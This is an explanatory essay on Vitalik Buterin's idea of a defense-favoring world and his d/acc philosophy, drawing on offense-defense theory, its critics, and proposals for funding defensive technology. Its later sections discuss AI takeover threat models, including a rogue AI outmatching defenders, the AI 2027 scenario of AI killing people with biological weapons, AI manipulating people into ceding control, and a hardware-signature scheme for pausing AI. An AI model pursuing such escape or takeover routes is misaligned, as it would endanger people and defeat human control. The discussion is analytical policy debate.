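# Vitalik Buterin's idea of a defense-favoring world

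## What the term means and the theory of attack and defense behind it

A defense-favoring world is one in which protecting oneself takes fewer resources than attacking others, for most of the ways people can harm each other. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum (a computing and payments network that no single party controls), uses the term in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay about which technologies people should speed up. He argues that open, freedom-respecting government is easier to sustain in such a world because people can stay safe without relying on a powerful central protector. He uses "attack" broadly to mean anything one party does against another's interests that the other feels a need to respond to, including computer break-ins and engineered viruses as well as invasions.

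The essay appeared on November 27, 2023. In October, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a "techno-optimist manifesto" that praised technology and the use of markets to build it. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a loose online movement whose members want technology in general to advance as fast as possible, was also gaining followers at the time. In mid-November, the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to quit. Much of the surrounding debate was about whether OpenAI was rushing toward superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

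Buterin shared much of the accelerationists' enthusiasm and thought that delaying technology by even a decade would do enormous harm. But he also thought that technology's direction matters as much as its speed, and that the profit motive alone will not lead to the right direction. Drawing on the OpenAI affair, he objected that too many of the other camp's plans for averting disaster give extreme power to a few people and hope that they use it wisely.

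### Hobbes and the need for a protector

Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) is the classic statement of the bargain Buterin hopes to avoid, in which people give up freedom in return for safety. Hobbes asked how people would live with no power over them to keep the peace. The weakest person, he argued, can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others, so nobody is strong enough to feel safe. Even someone content with what they have must worry that a neighbor will attack, and the sensible precaution is to attack first. People farm and build little because they cannot count on keeping the results. They therefore agree with one another to submit to a sovereign, the Leviathan, strong enough to frighten all of them into keeping the peace.

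Hobbes wrote that no fixed number of people is enough for security, since the number depends on the enemy they fear. He also observed that kings live in a lawless condition toward one another without the misery it brings individuals, because their forts and garrisons shelter their subjects' work. Both side remarks imply that the need for a protector depends on how easy people are to hurt, which technology can change.

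### Jervis's four worlds

Robert Jervis, a political scientist, built a theory of relations between states around the same variable. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from the fact that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone but burglars, but the navy Britain needed to protect its shipping threatened every country with a coast or colonies. States cope with this problem better than individuals in Hobbes's state of nature because states are harder to destroy. A state that is easy to destroy has reason either to join a larger, safer unit or to keep a big army and attack at the slightest provocation.

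How bad the dilemma gets depends partly on the offense-defense balance, which Jervis broke into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces for attack. The second is whether a state with a given set of forces does better to strike first or to wait. The first question governs arms races. Suppose fifty cents offsets a dollar. If a rival spends an extra dollar, the state responds with fifty cents, the rival responds with twenty-five, and the race dies out once the two sides have added about two dollars between them. If it takes two dollars to offset one, the responses grow to two, four and eight dollars, and they keep growing until bankruptcy or war stops them.

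Jervis's other variable is whether observers can tell forces for defense from forces for attack. Together the two variables give four worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces for attack and defense look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states must arm and behave like aggressors, and crises reward whoever strikes first. | The dilemma persists in a milder form: peaceful states can usually find levels of arms that leave all of them secure. |
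| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed: a state that buys weapons for attack gives the others warning. | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy weapons for attack, and aggressors give themselves away. |

Jervis thought most of history belongs in the top right, because fortifications make attack harder than defense, but the army behind them can usually march out and attack too. A defensive advantage does little for peace if nobody knows about it. Europe before 1914 came close to the top left because its leaders believed that the attacker had a large advantage, when trenches and machine guns in fact favored the defender. Jervis argued that Europe would have been in the bottom right if its leaders had understood the weapons they already owned.

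Buterin is asking for the right-hand column, but he also needs the bottom row, because people can favor defensive technologies only if they can identify them. Delegates to the disarmament talks of the 1920s and 1930s despaired of telling defensive weapons from offensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga remarked that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Jervis granted that many cases have no answer, but he proposed that a weapon is purely defensive if it can keep the enemy out but can't enter the enemy's land. Forts and fixed guns pass this test. Anti-aircraft missiles seem to pass as well, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Buterin also concedes that some cases are unclear, and compares "defense" to "freedom", a word that people find useful even though they disagree about exactly what it covers.

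Buterin lists nuclear weapons as favoring offense. Jervis agreed that no state can defend its cities against them, but argued that the effect is much the same as if defense had the advantage, because an attacker knows that destruction will follow in return. His argument applies only when the attacker is known and has something to lose, so it does not cover an engineered plague, which, as Buterin points out, someone could release without anyone learning who made it.

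### The balance as a ratio of costs

Jervis's dollar test had to be made more precise before anyone could apply it. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. The higher the ratio, the better for defense.

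An invented example shows how the ratio affects politics. Ten communities each have a budget of 10. At a ratio of 3, a community that spends its whole budget on defense can be conquered only by an attacker who spends 30, which no single neighbor has. Spending a little over 3 is enough to keep the community safe from any one neighbor, and the rest can go to schools and roads.

If the ratio falls to one half, an attacker needs only 5 to overcome a defense of 10, so an aggressor with a budget of 10 can take two neighbors. If it keeps their budgets, it has 30 in the next round, enough to take six more, and it can take the rest in the round after that. No community can defend itself alone, because holding off an attack of 10 would take a defense of 20. Hobbes's advice to strike first becomes sound, and the alternative is to pool budgets under a common protector.

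If a league can use its whole defense wherever an attack falls, it can withstand everyone else combined when *r* × *s* is greater than 1 − *s*, where *r* is the ratio and *s* is the league's share of all resources. This means that *s* must exceed 1/(1 + *r*). At a ratio of 3, the threshold is a quarter, so the ten communities could form leagues of three, three and four, each safe even if the other two joined forces. At a ratio of one half, the threshold is two thirds, so safety requires a single league of at least seven communities, and those outside it could not resist it. At any ratio below 1, at most one league can be secure. Above 9, each of the ten communities could withstand all the others combined.

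The arithmetic assumes equal budgets. Jervis likewise said that aggression becomes next to impossible when defense has a large enough advantage and states are roughly equal in size. A community with a budget of 40 could overrun its neighbors even at a ratio of 3. So could four ordinary communities acting together, though Jervis doubted that such alliances last, because the partners expect to quarrel over the spoils. He wrote that the pattern also holds inside states, where rulers consolidate power when conquest is easy, for instance by destroying the feudal barons.

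### What the critics doubt

Scholars have argued over this theory for decades, and their oldest complaint is that the balance between attack and defense is hard to measure. After the 1973 war, early studies suggested that anti-tank missiles had given the advantage back to defense, since a $20,000 missile could destroy a tank worth half a million. Closer study left Jervis himself unable to reach a firm judgment. Comparing the prices of two weapons does not show the cost of winning a campaign, which also depends on how many missiles miss and what else is on the field.

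Widening the definition also creates problems. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) argued that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, and he counted doctrine, diplomacy and domestic politics among the factors that make it easy. In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, Lynn-Jones (2001) reports critics' objections that a balance with so many factors is impossible to measure and that the prediction is close to a tautology. Critics also objected that Glaser and Kaufmann's narrower ratio confuses the balance with the power and skill of the two sides.

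Scholars also question whether technology sets the balance at all. In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber (2000) examined four famous cases since 1850 (railroads, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons). He concluded that technology can occasionally favor one side, but that leaders' beliefs about the balance have little effect on whether they go to war. The second finding contradicts Jervis's reading of 1914. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, first presented in 1995, Fearon likewise found the support for the theory from European wars "decidedly mixed".

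In *Military Power*, Biddle (2004) emphasized what he called force employment, the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its equipment. The same new weapon can have opposite effects depending on how the forces facing it fight. Troops who know how to disperse and take cover may survive fire that would destroy troops who do not.

Some of these objections matter more to Buterin's idea than others. Lieber and Fearon were testing whether the balance between attack and defense explains war. Buterin's main concern is what the weak must give up for security and what kind of government they accept to get it. Mixed evidence on the causes of war has little bearing on that concern. The closest scholarly parallel to his claim is a less prominent use of the theory, which Lynn-Jones mentions in passing, to explain how many states there are and how large they grow.

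Biddle's point is more serious because, if a weapon's value depends on its user's skill, a cheap defensive tool protects only those who have learned to use it, and large organizations are often better at learning. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda similarly find that drones can strengthen Taiwan's defense only if Taiwan buys them economically, can keep producing them and adapts its doctrine to them.

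A more modest theory survives. Lynn-Jones advised scholars to stop looking for a single offense-defense balance and to accept that there are several, between particular pairs of states, within regions and across the globe. Comparing the cost of attack with the cost of defense makes sense within one such contest, once the parties, their goals and their competence are specified. Calling a whole world defense-favoring is a bolder claim, because it means adding up many contests and an attacker can choose among them.

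If the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* is right, a modest improvement in defense could leave a very offense-favoring world worse off than before. In the model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defense has a strong advantage, because a little spending on arms is then enough to deter an attack. As attack gets easier, their welfare falls and then partly recovers, so they are worst off somewhere between the two extremes.

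### Differential technology development

Buterin took his ideas about which technologies to build from another literature, because Jervis did not address that question. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that people could block a feasible and profitable technology forever, but thought they could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He called this differential technological development. For example, he thought research on vaccines and diagnostics should stay ahead of biological weapons.

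The Oxford paper that Buterin cites, by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), developed the idea into a general principle that funders and governments should delay technologies that raise risk and advance those that lower it. A technology can lower risk by making a dangerous one safer, by protecting society from its effects, or by replacing it while providing similar benefits, as solar panels can replace coal.

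Buterin named his own version d/acc, in response to e/acc. The *d* stands for defense, and also for decentralization, democracy and differential. He linked the older principle to government: he prefers defenses that work without a large central operator, and he expects a world full of them to have less need for a powerful state to keep order. A worldwide surveillance system that caught every would-be bioterrorist could count as risk-reducing technology under the Oxford definition, but it is close to what Buterin fears, because everyone's safety would depend on whoever ran it. Bostrom's later work, by contrast, describes a "vulnerable world" in which some reachable technology would cause catastrophe by default and only far stronger central control might prevent it. Buterin's evidence begins with a contrast between the mountains of Switzerland and of Zomia, in the Southeast Asian highlands,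 which sheltered people, and the open Eurasian steppe, which did not.

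## Buterin's case that cheap defense protects freedom

Nearly everyone accepts that where defense is easy, fewer people die, attackers destroy less, and people waste less time on conflict. Buterin starts from this point in *My techno-optimism*. He thinks people overlook that easy defense also helps free government, and he uses geography to argue for this.

### Mountains, islands and steppe

Buterin's main example is Switzerland, which gives its cantons, or provinces, a great deal of power and settles major questions by referendum. Many residents do not know who the president is. Buterin credits the country's survival despite this loose government partly to skillful politics and partly to the Alps. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, he added that the mountains protected the Swiss while the Nazis surrounded them. He takes another example, the stateless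 societies of Zomia, from James C. Scott's *The Art of Not Being Governed*. He also draws on the historian Sarah Paine's contrast between sea powers, which are protected by water and tend toward trade and openness, and land powers such as those of the steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. He thinks people do best where trade is easy and invasion is hard.

One strength of these cases is that free government cannot explain why the Alps are easy to defend. But people can move. Scott argues that many of Zomia's inhabitants had fled the taxes and conscription of the valley states, so the hills may have attracted people who already wanted no ruler. Buterin also chose the cases, and other evidence fits less well. Tokugawa Japan was an island country with a closed and rigidly ranked society, and Britain, which he names as an open sea power, ruled a large part of the world without its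 consent. Good natural defenses are evidently not enough to make a country free, but Buterin needs only the weaker claim that easy defense removes one of the main reasons for accepting a strong ruler.

Distance used to protect people as well. Buterin quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Even a despot could not watch every village, and had to rely on officials who did not fully carry out his orders. Modern transport weakened the protection of distance in the twentieth century, and Buterin expects AI to remove the limit on how much a ruler can watch. He told 80,000 Hours that the Russian authorities now let a protest go ahead, identify the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and knock on their doors days or months later. A robot army would also remove the chance that soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. If he is right, Hobbes's bargain gets worse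 with time, because a protector who turns bad becomes harder to escape or remove.

Buterin cited polls he had run on social media as a sign that others share this fear. He asked whether people would rather see a single group monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see everyone wait ten years, varying the platform and the monopolist. A majority chose the delay in all nine cases, by at least two to one in seven of them. But Michael Nielsen (2023) pointed out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that Buterin's followers are likely to distrust central authority already, since he created an alternative to state-run money.

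### Why punishment needs a judge

Buterin's next step in the argument drew on Gitcoin Grants, which funds open-source software and other shared projects around Ethereum. It uses quadratic funding, which tops up donations from a common pool and gives more weight to the number of donors than to the size of their gifts. In the fourth round, some of the largest sums went to Twitter influencers, whom part of the community considered harmful. Buterin thought the problem was that donors could signal that a project did good but not that it did harm. A fully neutral version of the scheme would fund both sides of a war. For the fifth round he proposed negative contributions, which would let a donor pay a dollar to reduce one project's funding and leave more for the others, but many participants hated the idea.

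Buterin saw the reaction as part of a general pattern in which crowds can reward good work by adding up many small judgments, but tend toward mob justice when they try to punish the same way. So even very democratic organizations leave punishment to a central board, and a community that has to punish often ends up with a powerful judge.

Tolerance is one way to reduce the need for punishment, and Buterin thinks it explains much of the value of freedom. For harms too serious to tolerate, he turns to protection. If computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. If vaccines arrive quickly, health authorities have less reason to go after people who spread a disease. He concedes that protection does not work everywhere, since nobody wants a world in which everyone wears body armor.

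Two funding rounds are weak evidence for a claim about human psychology, and there is also evidence against it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented fishing and irrigation communities whose members had watched one another and fined cheats for generations, largely without the state's help. But those groups were small, and their members had to keep living together. Buterin's claim is more plausible on the internet, where a stranger can attack from anywhere and return under a new name.

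### Four kinds of defense

Buterin divides defensive technology into the physical and the digital. He splits the physical part by scale, into large things and microscopic ones, chiefly germs. He splits the digital part by whether reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is. He calls the protection cyber defense when they would agree, as when someone breaks into a digital wallet, and info defense when they may never agree, as when someone posts a claim that others call misinformation.

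At the large scale, he cares more about supplies than missile shields. He notes that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so he favors equipment that lets a home or village support itself. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected during the war, and he would like an equivalent for electricity and food. Starlink is an awkward model because its users depend on one company, even though they don't need local cables. He is warier of weapons, even those that serve a defender well. He told 80,000 Hours that Ukraine destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet cheaply and without a navy of its own. But someone who starts building weapons to help Ukraine cannot know who will be using them in five years.

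Buterin's main biological example is clean air. In the interview he imagined a plague that kills 45 percent of those infected and has a reproduction number of 18, meaning that each case infects 18 others if nobody does anything. Filters or ultraviolet lamps might clear a typical virus particle from a room in a minute instead of an hour. He guessed that this could cut the reproduction number to nine or less without anyone changing their behavior. At nine, the outbreak would still grow quickly, and masks, tests and vaccines would have to prevent more than eight of every nine remaining infections before it began to shrink.

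Buterin emphasizes zero-knowledge proofs for cyber defense. These are cryptographic methods of proving a statement without revealing anything else. Many websites make visitors who hide their location or connect from certain poorer countries solve picture puzzles, to guard against automated attacks. With a zero-knowledge proof, a visitor could instead show that they hold a valid government ID without showing whose it is. The same ID always produces the same code, so the site can spot one person posing as many but cannot learn the person's name. Governments would still issue the IDs, although he suggests that cryptocurrency holdings could serve instead.

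Buterin's favorite example of info defense is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and an algorithm that anyone can inspect displays the notes that people across the political spectrum approve of. A large faction therefore cannot get a note displayed on its own. Buterin acknowledges that some people find the results insufficient so far.

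### What goes wrong without each part

Buterin tied free government more firmly to easy defense in a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025). He wrote that when defense is hard, the likely result is what Hobbes called a war of all against all, and then rule by the strongest. He defended combining defense, decentralization and acceleration by asking what happens to people who give up one of them.

Some people want to spread powerful technology widely, regardless of whether it helps attackers. This may prevent one group from ruling the world. But Buterin argues that where attack is easy, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as a protector and staying in power permanently.

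Buterin disagrees with people who accept central control for the sake of safety, because he thinks the center is often the source of the danger. His evidence comes from the Covid pandemic. Research funded by several governments may have caused it, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and compulsory measures provoked a lasting political backlash. The origin of the virus is still disputed. The other two examples show that central bodies make serious mistakes, but he does not show that decentralized ones would have made fewer.

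Buterin objects to slowing technology down because delay does harm and because whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead. He grants that restraint sometimes works for a while, as it has with nuclear weapons.

Buterin writes that he wants defense like that of Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". He does not elaborate, but castles show that a cost ratio favoring defense is not enough for his purposes. A small garrison could hold a castle against a much larger army. Only the rich could build one, though, and most people lived under a protector to whom they owed labor and obedience. For defense to protect freedom as he intends, ordinary people must also be able to afford it and run it themselves.

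He illustrates this with a story set in 2042. A new virus appears, and prediction markets put the chance of at least 10,000 cases at 60 percent. Laboratories have already sequenced it, and owners of pocket air testers can download an update that detects it. Within weeks, any modern medical facility will be able to make a vaccine from open-source instructions. Most people just rely on filtered air. A person with an immune condition lets an AI assistant running on their own device pick the safest restaurants. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when a tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. Two months later the virus is gone, although it could have been five times worse than Covid.

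The ending depends heavily on the filters. Suppose the 60 percent neither catch the virus nor pass it on. Each case then infects 40 percent as many people as before, so the outbreak shrinks only if the filters have already brought the reproduction number below 2.5. The plague from the interview has a reproduction number of nine after filtering, so each case would still infect 3.6 people. Stopping it would require about 89 percent of people to cooperate, which is a lot to expect without compulsion.

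In *Balance of power* (December 2025), Buterin worries that economies of scale concentrate power, because an organization with twice the resources of a rival can often make more than twice the progress. In the past, rivals caught up by copying products and hiring one another's workers, but companies can now sell access to a technology while keeping control of it. He wants policy and engineering to spread technology more widely, for instance through common standards and tools that work with a dominant company's products even without its consent. Spreading power also gives more people dangerous abilities, and he relies on defensive technology to make that tolerable.

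### Cheap weapons and the threat of retaliation

There is an old argument that free people should want weapons spread widely too. In *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), George Orwell proposed that ages tend toward despotism when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, whereas a cheap and simple weapon gives ordinary people a chance. In his view, muskets made the American and French revolutions possible because craftsmen could produce them almost anywhere, while tanks and bombers favored the state. He expected the atomic bomb, which only three or four countries could afford to build, to leave a few super-states unable to conquer one another and safe from revolt.

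On this view, the weak are safe when they can hurt the strong, because a ruler who would suffer for oppressing people has to bargain with them. Better defenses could even make the weak less safe, since rulers can use those defenses too.

Much of this is compatible with Buterin's position. Orwell was writing about the cost and complexity of weapons, and a cheap, simple weapon such as a musket can be used for defense as well as attack. Both writers think that power spreads when useful tools are cheap and easy to make. They differ over weapons fit only for destruction, though Orwell had doubts about these too. He wrote that if the atomic bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle, it might have ended the centralized police state, or it might have "plunged us back into barbarism". A cheap weapon of mass destruction would endanger everyone, not just the people nearby, as a musket does. The threat of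 retaliation also does not deter someone who can release a plague anonymously.

That reply does not fully answer the point about rulers. If a government becomes as hard to hurt as its citizens, they may be safer from their neighbors but lose a means of resisting the government. Something else must then make the government need their cooperation, such as elections, strikes or soldiers who can refuse an order. Buterin fears that robot armies would remove the check provided by such soldiers, and defensive technologies like better air filters would not restore it.

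### Technologies that serve both sides

Nielsen doubted that anyone can reliably sort technologies into offensive and defensive, because most are in some sense dual use. Many countries with nuclear weapons call them defensive. Judging a technology by its effects doesn't solve the problem, since a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine, and nobody would call the vaccine a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the same problem for AI. Developing AI to defend against AI-enabled threats may also speed up the development of ways to attack, shifting the balance between offense and defense unpredictably.

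Buterin had already conceded that some cases are unclear. His answer is to favor tools that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying. Air filters and solar panels clearly qualify, because people cannot use them to attack their neighbors.

Software that finds security holes is harder to justify on these grounds, because it helps attackers as much as defenders. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if everyone had a perfect bug finder, developers would run it before releasing their code, and attackers would find nothing left to exploit. This works for new software whose developers fix what they find, but it doesn't help people who depend on old software that nobody maintains.

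The word "defensive" is also easy to abuse. Buterin said in the same interview that when he recommends something to Ethereum developers, perhaps 10 percent of the response is changed behavior and 90 percent is people redescribing what they were already doing. An arms maker or an AI company could easily redescribe its existing work as d/acc. Anyone funding defense would do better to ask who can use each tool first and what an attacker could do with it.

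### Who pays for defense

Nielsen also objected that Buterin had faulted the profit motive without explaining how to change the market. Safety is often a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they pay. A café owner who installs air filters also protects the customers' families but cannot charge them for it, so café owners buy fewer filters than the public as a whole would want. Nielsen's example was the Covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thought the world would be better off in the long run if the makers had earned ten times the profit.

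Research on the security of AI systems also focuses more on attack than on defense. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) examined 16 surveys of the field and found that 11 cited more papers on attack than on defense, by as much as 34 to 1. Citation counts are a crude measure of effort, and part of the gap exists because the most lopsided surveys each covered a particular class of attack. Still, defensive work in those areas tended to come later and in reaction to the attacks.

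Buterin accepts the problem and adds that his own aims make it worse, because many businesses make money by controlling what they sell and he wants technologies that no one controls. He proposes finding better ways of giving money away. One is quadratic funding, which favors broad support over a single rich backer and needs no committee to pick the winners. A project that receives gifts of *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on is due a total of (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)². If a hundred people give $1 each, the total is $10,000, of which a common pool supplies $9,900, whereas the pool adds nothing to a single gift of $100. When the pool is too small to pay these sums in full, the organizers scale them down.

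Critics complain that the method turns into a popularity contest, in which project leaders spend their time campaigning and the obscure software that everyone else's programs rely on gets nothing. Deep funding, Buterin's newer scheme, is meant to fix this with a map of which projects depend on which. Jurors judge, for example, whether project A or project B contributed more to project C, and by how much. They don't have to judge what a project is worth to humanity, a kind of question people answer badly. In one study, people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds and about the same to save 200,000. Because the map has far too many links for people to assess, anyone may submit an AI model that estimates them all. The jurors assess a small random sample, and the scheme uses the mix of models that best fits their answers.

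Both schemes divide a pot of money, but neither determines where the money comes from. Balvi, a fund for open-source work against airborne disease, came about by accident. In 2021 Buterin received a huge gift of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency, and gave many of them to a Covid relief group in India. He expected the group to get at most $25 million for them, but it got $470 million, and part of that went to Balvi.

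Defense cannot depend on such windfalls. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that many neglected protections against disease would need perhaps $5 billion of government money at most, which a rich state could provide far more easily than volunteers could. In 2025 he also proposed legal liability, which could push some owners of vulnerable equipment to pay for their own protection. Governments are the most likely source of money for much of the rest, so people who want to rely less on a central government for protection may first have to persuade it to fund these defenses.

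## The case that defense cannot be relied on

### Too little time

Even well-funded defenses take years to build and install. Buterin wrote in 2025 that the most compelling criticism of his original essay was that there may not be enough time. People worried about AI safety had told him that his plan would suit a world in which strong AI was 50 years away. They expected AI as capable as people within about three years, and superintelligence about three years after that. They argued that on this schedule, speeding up good technologies is not enough, and governments must also slow down the dangerous ones, even if powerful people object.

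Buterin admitted that he had offered no specific way to slow anything down, so he asked what regulation he would support if the risk from AI were high and superintelligence were perhaps five years away.

Buterin was wary of ordinary safety rules because legislators tend to write them for current technology. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required safety tests mainly for models that cost more than $100 million to train. By the end of that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million, by his figures. He also thought militaries were the most likely cause of a superintelligence disaster, and governments usually exempt their militaries from safety rules.

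Buterin's milder proposal was legal liability for harm done by AI. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI is for, and the fear of lawsuits would push them toward AI that keeps checking with a person. Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold liable the companies that build models or rent them out, and the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks. Making owners liable could lead many people to secure their computers. But courts act after the harm, and no company could pay for a disaster on the scale he has in mind. Lawsuits and insurance also take years to change how people behave, so liability is a weak answer to the objection about time.

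Buterin would support a way to pause AI through its hardware if he were convinced that something stronger was needed. The pause could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Consumer devices would be exempt, but each industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that stops it from running unless it receives new signatures every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the signers could not keep one country's data centers running while they shut down another's.

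Buterin chose hardware because AI quality has depended heavily on computing power through several generations of the technology. He thinks a tenfold to hundredfold cut in computing power could decide whether people stop a runaway AI. He also thinks that a year of work in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency.

The scheme cleverly limits the signers' central power by letting them stop everyone at once but not single anyone out. Any one signer could still halt most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, so much depends on who the signers are. Chips made before the scheme began would keep running without signatures, so governments would have to agree on it years before the emergency. They would also have to accept it for their own militaries.

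Buterin calls liability and the pause temporary stopgaps. If a supercomputer can do something, he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do it five years later. Since the pause exempts laptops, it could not delay a dangerous ability for much longer than that unless it also slowed the research that lets such abilities run on less computing power. The defenses would have to be ready before the delay ended.

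Buterin's critics are therefore right that building defenses is not enough if superintelligence is close, and he more or less agrees. Recent progress in AI has also strengthened their case. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin observed that AI had gone from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in 2026.

### Dangers with no defense

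More time helps only if there is a defense to build. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom examined the possibility that no defense exists against some technologies. He called a world vulnerable if, at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments have limited ability to stop people before they act, states have limited ability to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that almost any act will appeal to someone.

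In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, individuals can make a nuclear weapon from common materials such as glass and metal. Banning the materials would end modern life, but allowing them would eventually lead to the destruction of cities. Bostrom concluded that stabilizing such a world would take far stronger preventive policing and global governance. In an extreme version, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. He offered this as a thought experiment, and his paper does not mainly argue that the world is vulnerable.

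The earlier arithmetic of leagues shows why he reached that conclusion. If attacking takes a hundredth of the resources that defending does, a league needs more than 99 percent of the world's resources to be secure, and holdouts with the remaining 1 percent could nearly match it. As the resources needed to attack approach zero, the league can't tolerate any outsiders, so it has to be a world government. It can't tolerate a dissenter inside it either, so it has to watch everyone.

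Nielsen made a similar objection to d/acc in particular. He pointed out that societies are often good at governing dangerous technologies once they see the danger. Countries agreed on treaties to protect the ozone layer, and worse threats tend to provoke stronger responses. He saw d/acc as a way to strengthen such responses. But he worried about what he called "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivial to make once people knew how. If such a recipe got out, there would be no time to respond, so he thought the only sensible way to govern one is never to discover it. He considered d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, and a good start that misses the central long-run problem if they do.

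Buterin answers that the center is often the source of the risk, and cites the freedom tag as an example of where centralized safety can lead. The economist Robin Hanson also had doubts about Bostrom's picture. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he was skeptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable to dangers like easy nukes, and warned about relying too much on governance.

Buterin's reply gives good reason to fear surveillance as a remedy. A government that can see everything could make itself impossible to remove, and the tags would have to stay on for as long as the dangerous knowledge existed. But the reply does not show that every danger has a defense, and nobody knows whether recipes for ruin exist. Cheap defenses are worth having either way. They would not help against easy nukes, but each danger that air filters or secure software can handle is one less reason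 to watch people.

Nielsen's remedy would also be hard to combine with d/acc. To keep people from discovering something, someone has to decide which research is off limits, ideally without explaining why. This gives whoever decides a lot of secret power and conflicts with Buterin's preference for fast, open science.

### A lead that nothing can offset

Superintelligence could also upset the balance by making one side so capable that the usual drawbacks of attacking hardly matter. Many people who fear an AI takeover think that a small lead in intelligence would bring a very large lead in attacking power, and that people might get only one try at making superintelligence safe. In his 2023 essay, Buterin took comfort from cases where newer technology had repaired damage done by older technology, as with smog and the ozone layer. But those repairs came after years of visible harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky,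 who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, argues that people must make it safe on the "first critical try", because a failure would leave nobody to try again.

Much depends on how far extra intelligence can make up for fewer resources. Suppose a rogue AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources, everyone else can put the other 99 percent into defense, and attacking costs three times as much as defending. To win, the AI must get about 300 times as much out of each dollar as its opponents do. It might manage this if the returns to intelligence don't diminish, but if they diminish quickly, people with weaker AI but far more computers and weapons can beat it. If attacking cost six times as much as defending, the AI would need twice as large an advantage. Better defenses therefore help in either case, but nobody can say whether they would help enough.

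Some opponents of a single global AI project want many companies and people to develop many AIs, so that none becomes much stronger than the rest. In 2023 Buterin himself worried that this balance of power would be unstable. He had found it hard to keep several competing versions of things alive within Ethereum, and many ordinary markets turn into monopolies. An AI that can improve itself might pull ahead of the others very quickly, and he saw nothing that could restore the balance once AIs were more powerful than people. Nielsen thought this was probably true, because the winner takes most of the market in many information businesses.

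Buterin's preferred solution was for people to merge with AI. Developers would first build AI as a tool instead of an independent agent. Virtual reality, sensors that read muscle signals, and devices that connect to the brain would then tie people and machines more closely together, until superintelligence was a combination of the two. With a person involved at each step, there would be less reason to hand the planning to a machine whose goals might differ. Since these devices could read and write to people's minds, Buterin wanted open-source developers who care about security to lead the work.

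Nielsen was more pessimistic because he thought technology gives control to the people who make the tools, even when the tools are open source. Anyone may legally modify an open-source web browser, but very few people have the skill to do it. He conceded that a superintelligent assistant might rewrite the browser on request, but pointed out that knowing exactly what to ask for is also a rare skill.

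Buterin's own essay also includes a claim that creates a problem for the merging proposal. He argued that in any competition, civilizations in which humans give up control would outperform those in which they insist on keeping it. An AI that has to wait for a person to approve each step will probably be slower than one that doesn't, however good the connection to the person's brain. So merging might keep people in charge only if something else restrained the competition, such as a treaty or the hardware pause.

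In July 2025 Buterin argued more directly that defense could hold, in a response to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objected that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about where it is now, even though medicine makes enormous progress by then. A world that could cure most diseases could presumably also do a lot to detect and block a new one. He made similar arguments about hacking and about AI that persuades people to give up control. For instance, people could have their own AI advisers to warn them about manipulation. He thought an AI victory was far from certain by any of these routes.

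Buterin fairly criticizes scenarios in which only the attacker can use new technology, but his argument depends on how quickly advances spread. A company could keep its best AI to itself for a year, and the AI would have no reason to share what it learned before an attack. Better air filters also do nothing until someone has installed them in millions of buildings. Buterin's answer is strong if progress is gradual, but if one AI pulls ahead as quickly as he feared in 2023, most of the defenses he describes would arrive too late.

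### Trusting whoever is ahead

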